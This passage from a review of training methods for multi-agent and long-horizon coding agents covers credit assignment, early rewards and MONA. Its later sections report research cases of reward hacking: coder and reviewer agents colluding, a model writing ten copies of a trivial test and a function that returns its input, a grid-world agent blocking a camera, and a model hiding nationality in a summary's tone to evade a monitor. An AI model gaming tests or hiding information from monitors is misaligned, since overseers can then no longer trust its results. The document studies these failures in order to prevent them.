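| One agent, GRPO | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Pair, untrained | 20.7% | 24.6% |
| Pair, shared reward (MAGRPO) | 21.3% | 25.4% |
| Pair, best reinforcement-learning result | 23.7% | 28.2% |
| Pair, MAS-OPD | 27.8% | 32.1% |

An untrained pair of agents scored slightly higher than a single trained agent. Training the pair on a shared reward with MAGRPO added less than a point, well within the variation between runs.

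MAS-OPD replaces the reward with a teacher that re-scores each agent's tokens, as in the distillation methods for single agents. If the program returns 11:00 and the test expects 12:00, the agents see only that the two disagree. The teacher is also told which one is wrong, so in later turns it can favour correcting that one and leaving the other alone, whereas a reward of 0 would penalise both agents.

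The teacher scores every token twice, once in the agent's role and once in its partner's. Training gives extra weight to tokens that suit the agent's role better than its partner's, so that the two models don't learn the same skills.

The gains over reinforcement learning are large, about four points at both sizes. It is unclear how much of this comes from assigning blame correctly, because the smaller agents also learned from a stronger 14-billion-parameter teacher.

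### Coders and testers on real repositories

Contest problems are much smaller than repository tasks. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) applies the two roles to real bug reports by training one model as both bug fixer and test writer, with rewards based on execution results. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but that figure reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the test-writing role helped.

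*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* gives better evidence for a separate reward. The agent's tests improved roughly a third as much without the component that rewards tests for catching faulty variants of the patch as they did with the full reward.

The same work uses the Shapley value to divide credit among the assertions in a test. Each faulty variant is worth one unit (before weighting by type of fault), shared equally among the assertions that catch it. Suppose one assertion catches three variants and another catches two, including one that the first also catches. Their shares are 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to the four variants caught. Equal sharing gives the exact Shapley value for this kind of problem, and the results of a single test run are enough to compute it. Dividing credit between a coder and a reviewer takes additional runs, because the team has to work again without one of them.

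No one seems to have published work on training a coder jointly with a review-writing agent on repository tasks. A written review is harder to reward than a test because nobody can run it. Its value depends on whether the coder's next draft improves, but the coder may ignore good advice.

### A lead agent and its subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, avoids part of the problem by training only the lead agent, so it doesn't have to divide credit between that agent and its subagents. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their replies like tool output. Freezing them also gives the lead agent a stable environment to learn in.

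In the clock-change task, a lead agent might tell a subagent to repair the loop that adds up the hours in the report module. If the subagent does so correctly and the tests still fail, the penalty correctly falls only on the instruction. But if a subagent carries out a good instruction badly, the lead agent is still penalized. Over many rollouts, the lead agent would learn which jobs these particular subagents can handle, and some of those lessons could be wrong for better subagents. Moonshot trains the lead agent with small subagents before moving to larger ones.

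The reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term rewards the final result. The second rewards creating subagents, because the lead agent otherwise tends to end up doing everything itself. This gives it an incentive to launch subagents with nothing useful to do, so the third term rewards finished subtasks. Trivial subtasks can also earn that reward. Moonshot reduces the weights on the second and third terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the result.

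Moonshot also limits rollouts by critical steps, which count only the longest-running subagent in each parallel group. If the lead agent takes one step to launch subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps cuts the total to 16. Adding an idle five-step subagent to the original group leaves the total at 31, so padding earns no reward, but the wasted compute carries no penalty.

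On BrowseComp, a difficult web-search benchmark, the team scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single Kimi K2.5 agent. But a single agent with better context management scored 74.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a team. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts, the team raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. Search tasks like these divide easily into independent parts, whereas subagents that edit the same codebase can break each other's work.

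Running many subagents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as lead agents, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running in parallel, but its speed-up was no greater than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Speed also depends on avoiding repeated work and needless waiting.

Zhang's survey of agent teams calls Moonshot's Kimi the clearest public example of a trained lead agent, but notes that the company hasn't published enough about its data, optimiser and ablations for others to reproduce the result. The survey also found no method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a lead agent when to stop. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run coding agents in parallel, and Anthropic has described 16 Claude agents building a C compiler together. As of May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said whether it trains its agents to coordinate.

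### Agents that learn to satisfy each other

Training two agents together can teach them to agree with each other instead of doing what the user wanted. Suppose the coder and the reviewer from the earlier example each receive a reward of 1 whenever the reviewer approves the final patch. Their average reward is 0.70 if the reviewer approves only correct patches. Approving everything raises it to 1.00, but the share of correct patches falls to 40% because the coder is in effect working alone again.

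The same problem arises when one model both writes a program and tests it. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that can see its own program may write trivial tests for it, because it gains more reward as coder than it loses as tester. The usual remedy is to hide the program from the tester, but then the tests can't target that program's weaknesses.

Code-A1 instead trains two separate models with opposed rewards. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns more when the coder fails them. These rewards alone would encourage the tester to write incorrect tests, so the system runs every test on a reference solution, and half of the tester's reward depends on whether its tests are valid. The coder also has to pass tests that it failed earlier in training.

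In one case, a program for finding three numbers that sum to zero passed all the human-written tests even though it could return the same triplet twice. The tester learned to try inputs with many repeated numbers, which exposed the bug. The table gives average scores on three sets of short programming tasks.

| Source of the reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.2% | 60.8% | 68.4% |
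| Human-written tests | 56.2% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| One model in both roles, program hidden | 55.9% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Code-A1 | 57.0% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but it beat the single model by at most 1.5 points. When its tester couldn't see the program, the smallest coder scored 55.0%, below the single model. Separating the models therefore seems to help mainly by making it safe to show the tester the code. The single model never saw its program while writing tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how much collusion would have occurred if it had.

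Another safeguard is to freeze the reviewer so that it can't become more lenient, but the coder can still learn what the reviewer overlooks, as the web-page models did with their static judge. Using separate models isn't a complete defence either. Zhang warns that a coder and a judge from the same model family can drift towards the same mistakes.

CURE, Stronger-MAS and Code-A1 all check the agents against tests or solutions that neither agent wrote. This prevents the simplest kind of collusion, but it requires that someone has already specified correct behaviour in a form a program can check. Reviewers are most useful for qualities that tests miss, such as whether a patch fixes the cause or hides the symptom. For those qualities, a trainer would still need people to judge a sample of the finished work.

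## Short-horizon and long-horizon feedback compared

Feedback can have a short horizon because the task itself is short, as with SDPO's single-program contest problems, or because each action in a long task is scored only by what happens in the next few turns. Only in the second case can the feedback miss later consequences, which may be the ones that matter most, because a short task ends with its feedback.

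### A patch that passes now and breaks a later feature

A longer task in the usage-report library could require the agent to correct the weekly totals and, much later, add invoices that use the same time-conversion helper. At turn 10, the agent can either patch the report module to add or remove an hour in weeks when the clocks change, or repair the helper. With the patch, the tests for weekly totals pass two turns later. Repairing the helper takes ten turns. The invoice tests run 100 turns after the choice and pass only if the agent repaired the helper. Passing each set of tests earns a reward of 1.

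Reinforcement learning algorithms often multiply a reward that arrives $k$ turns later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. A reward 100 turns away keeps about 37% of its weight when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 0.6% when $\gamma$ is 0.95.

| Discount factor | Value of the quick patch | Value of repairing the helper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
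| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, training favours the quick patch, although it earns half as much in total. A trainer can also truncate the feedback by counting only the rewards within a fixed number of turns. With a limit of 20 turns, both repairs earn 1, so training favours neither. With a limit of five, only the quick patch earns anything. GRPO with a final test result neither discounts nor truncates the feedback, since every turn gets the full result, however early the turn came.

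Instead of ignoring what lies beyond the limit, a trainer can put an estimate in its place:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^M \hat V(h_{t+M})$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ turns after turn $t$, $M$ is the limit, and $\hat V$ is the estimate of all later reward. Quick feedback can take later turns into account. For example, a judge who knows that invoices come next can mark down the quick patch at once. The value networks and branching methods described earlier also score single turns, but they base their estimates on final rewards, so they still reward an early action for a distant result.

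| | Short task | Long task, judged a few turns at a time | Long task, judged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | One answer and one test run | A few turns | The whole rollout |
| Noise | Low | Low, but a judge's biases remain | High, since many choices share one result |
| Cost per update | Low | Low only if the rollout also stops early | Dozens or hundreds of turns |
| Consequences missed | Any after the answer | Any beyond the limit that the judge doesn't foresee | Any after the rollout |
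| Room for multi-step reward hacking | Very little | Little, if the judge ignores actual outcomes | A lot |

Long-horizon feedback also does not capture the damage if the invoices are handled as a separate task next month, because the final reward covers only this rollout.

### Stopping the rollout at step 40

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares early and final rewards on real bug reports by training the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. TMax, an existing training recipe, runs each rollout to the end and rewards it for the share of tests passed. TMax-40 does the same but updates the model only on the first 40 steps. CER (Contextual Early Reward) stops each rollout at step 40, and a judge predicts the reward from the work so far.

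The experiments used three splits of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 tasks for training, 50 for choosing a checkpoint and 200 for the final test. The training and test tasks came from different repositories, except that Django had tasks in both sets in two of the splits.

| Training | Steps generated | Steps used in the update | Reward | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
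| None | – | – | – | 44.5% |
| TMax | All | All | Tests | 49.7% |
| TMax-40 | All | First 40 | Tests | 49.8% |
| CER | First 40 | First 40 | Judge's prediction | 51.6% |

TMax and TMax-40 scored about the same, so leaving the later steps out of the update did no visible harm, and CER's lead over them must come from its reward. But the lead is small, and the 95% intervals of about ±1 point cover only repeated evaluation of the trained models, not variation between training runs. It is safer to conclude that using an early prediction as the reward worked at least as well as using the real test results.

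Through the same 384-step checkpoint, CER used 52.7% fewer tokens than TMax, counting both the agent's tokens and the judge's. Its rollouts averaged 37.3 turns, compared with 60.2 for TMax. It also dropped 9.9% of groups because their attempts showed no difference, while TMax dropped 34.3%. If every turn used the same number of tokens, those two differences alone would reduce token use by about 55%. TMax-40 saves no tokens on generation because it has to finish each rollout to get the reward.

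Training with CER was also steadier. TMax reached its best validation score within 128 to 256 training steps, while CER was still improving at step 512, having used about as many tokens as TMax had at step 256. The entropy term in the loss stayed stable under CER but rose and became erratic under the test rewards. Rollouts grew shorter during training with CER and longer with the others. The small task set may explain part of the difference. The original TMax recipe used 14,600 tasks, and a model trained on only 250 may run out of useful test results sooner.

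### What the judge already knew

CER's judge depends heavily on earlier test results, though it doesn't run the tests during training. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol compared each task's past rollouts, labeled as passing or failing, and wrote a weighted rubric for the task. A search then adjusted the weights so that the rubric's scores agreed better with the test results. During training, a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, applied the rubric to all eight rollouts in a group.

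The criteria can be very specific. For a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, one criterion requires the agent to discover that a particular function fills part of a matrix with ones. A similar rubric for the clock-change bug would check for whether the agent had found the faulty offset in the helper. An agent that had not opened the helper by step 40 would score badly at that point, 24 turns before it submitted its patch.

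CER rewards the agent early, but it also changes the information behind the reward, which comes from completed rollouts and a much stronger model. In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that rubrics written by a weaker model during training gave too weak a signal to match the test rewards. The token count also leaves out the tokens used to collect the old rollouts and write the rubrics. A trainer who returns to the same tasks many times can reuse the rollouts and rubrics, but Cursor, which never trains on the same prompt twice, would gain much less.

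Their experiment on choosing among attempts is better evidence that unfinished work contains useful clues. The judge learned from past mistakes in judging other tasks and had no results for the task at hand. Every 20 steps it compared eight continuations, and the system extended the most promising ones. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, choosing after 20 steps solved 64.8% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for a random choice among complete attempts. Allowing 60 steps raised this to 67.6%. The best method that waited for complete attempts solved 63.4% and used nearly three times as many tokens as the 60-step search.

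### When an early prediction misleads

A prediction can come too early. On one of the three splits, Yao and colleagues trained CER with four different limits:

| Rollout stops at step | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48.1% |
| 20 | 48.3% |
| 30 | 49.8% |
| 40 | 52.7% |

TMax scored 49.7% on the same split, so the two shortest limits did slightly worse than waiting for the tests. In a sample of rollouts, the median agent began editing at step 22 and checking its edits at step 28. A judge at step 10 or 20 therefore sees mostly searching and reading, which are weak evidence of the result. Even the share of the correct files that an agent had touched barely predicted success. Its AUC peaked at 0.608 (0.5 is chance), because agents often open the right file and then write the wrong fix.

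Predictions also mislead when used to compare rollouts at different stages. The researchers had the judge score each of 500 rollouts on its own every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the final results being predicted were the same, because the judge gave higher scores when more work had been done. This bias does no harm when all eight attempts stop at step 40, since they share it. But a trainer who used the rise in score as credit for each step would reward almost everything the agent did.

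Early prediction works partly because agents rarely give up a wrong theory of the bug's cause, although the researchers noticed that they often recover from an unhelpful search. An agent that gave up a wrong theory at step 50 would look like a failure at step 40, and training would discourage its early steps. The opposite error is also possible, as in the invoice example, where the quick patch looks like a success until turn 110 unless the rubric mentions invoices.

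The judge's ranking matched the tests' in 60.9% of pairs of attempts with different test results, counting ties as errors. Some disagreements may reflect good work that a later mistake spoiled, but others must be misjudgements. When all eight attempts in a group have the same result, the tests can't show whether the judge's ranking is right. This was true of about 40% of the groups that CER trained on.

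In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues warn that step-level signals in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about progress. An agent could then seem to improve because it had learned to take steps that count as progress under those assumptions, whether or not they help complete the task. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using the official tests for the final scores. They also looked for signs of reward hacking and found no increase in early submissions during training.

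*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) also tested horizon length, using imitation. It trained command-line agents on progressively longer stretches of a teacher's work. Reliability rose substantially at first, but the gains shrank beyond an intermediate length. Training on all the short examples and then on a selected half of the long ones gave a more reliable agent than training on all the long ones. The experiment used no reward, so it can't show how far back to carry one. Like TMax-40, it suggests that the late part of a long rollout isn't always worth training on.

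### Approving each step in advance

CER shortens the horizon to save tokens and get a denser signal. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), shortens it for safety and aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. The paper defines this as an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone.

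In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also reinforces the earlier actions that made it possible, including any that prepared a cheat. MONA cuts that link. It trains each action $a$ in state $s$ to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, with the overseer supplying the foresight. In the invoice example, an overseer who knows the plan can approve of repairing the helper even though it takes longer. The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

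The coding experiment had two turns. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. In the second, it wrote a function to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to consider coverage. That rating had a weight of 0.1. The reward for the function was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten training runs for each method.

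Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far back they carried them. Suppose the rater gives 0.9 both to a varied set of tests and to ten copies of one trivial test. The agent's function passes eight of the varied tests but all ten copies. Leaving out the length penalty, the test-writing turn gets this much credit:

| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
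| Varied | 0.09 + 0.80 = 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Ten copies of a trivial test | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 | 0.09 |

The agents behaved as this arithmetic predicts. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by testing the same already sorted list ten times and writing a function that returned its input unchanged. That function is eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which saves another 0.016. Later in training, the agent's functions returned constants. MONA's agent sorted the list. Ordinary training ended with a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on the hidden tests.

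The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer because Gemini already solved such problems well, and the researchers expected no measurable improvement without this instruction. They believe the instruction affected exploration and learning in subtle ways, so the experiment is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how often coding agents would act on it.

### What kept the tests varied

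In the table above, MONA gives the agent no reason either to write trivial tests or to avoid them. Filan (2025) raised this in an interview with Lindner, who worked on MONA, published as *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Trivial tests are short and easy to write, so an agent might write them anyway. Lindner replied that the rater probably preferred more thorough tests without being asked to, and acknowledged that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

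Lindner considers this realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests strange without being able to say what the agent was trying to do. That seems fair, but it means the result depends on both the short horizon and the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest first step.

The coding experiment also allowed a hack that MONA can't prevent because it takes only one step. In the second turn, the agent could write a function that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty was the main deterrent to this hack.

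*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a different experiment from the same paper. In a small grid world, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice. Using the released results, Heath confirmed that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA's agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

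The overseer behind that result had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with one that learned from examples, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs also lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. They show that a usable overseer is hard to build with so little training, but not what longer training would do. Heath did not repeat the coding experiment.

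### The overseer's foresight as the limit

Under MONA, an agent learns to plan ahead only as far as the overseer's approval does. Farquhar and colleagues make this precise for one kind of approval, an estimate of the reward that would follow if an expert took over after the action. If $\pi$ is the expert's way of working, the agent learns to choose

$$\arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

By a standard theorem, this agent does at least as well as the expert if the estimates are accurate. It can do better, because recognising a good move is often easier than thinking of it. But it gets credit for a move only if the expert could make use of it afterwards. An unusual redesign that helps only after an equally unusual second step would therefore get no credit, and neither would the first step of a two-step hack.

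The paper illustrates what MONA gives up with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced it. Filan thinks this example overstates the loss, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and a reviewer who looked ten moves ahead might have approved of many of AlphaGo's other surprising moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer.

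A smaller version of this occurs with coding agents. A reviewer judging each summary on its own could easily have marked down Composer's short summaries for leaving things out, even though they worked better than the long ones.

Showing the overseer what happens after a step, in order to improve its feedback, can bring back reward hacking that short-horizon training prevents. Farquhar and colleagues found this in a task where a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. In the training data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, while MONA did not. But the encoding returned when the approval came from letting a frozen model make the decision and checking the result, even though training still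 optimised one step at a time.

This matters for the branching methods that measure credit, because approval based on their results would also reward any edit that helped the agent cheat in the continuation.

Filan raised Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that an overseer who only imagines the future may foresee a good result without noticing the bad way the agent would reach it. For example, a reviewer might approve a cache because it will speed up the usage reports, but overlook that it will keep serving old totals after a correction. Lindner agreed that approval can fail like this, especially if it relies on a powerful forecaster, but thought it less likely with a person who thinks through the steps.

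A trainer can choose a horizon between the two extremes. In the grid world, agents with very short horizons sometimes failed at the task when the approval was noisy. Longer horizons helped, but still longer ones brought back the cheating. The safe range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps. On a real codebase, nobody knows in advance how many steps the easiest hack will take. Many of the hacks described earlier, such as editing a test or pasting in a published fix, take one or two. MONA offers little protection against those, so a trainer would still need monitors and better tests.

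In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually detect a hack and correct the reward. The multi-step attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that reasoning harder to rely on. But for ordinary bug fixes with sound tests, the final result is still hard to replace, since the best early predictor in these experiments had to be trained on it.
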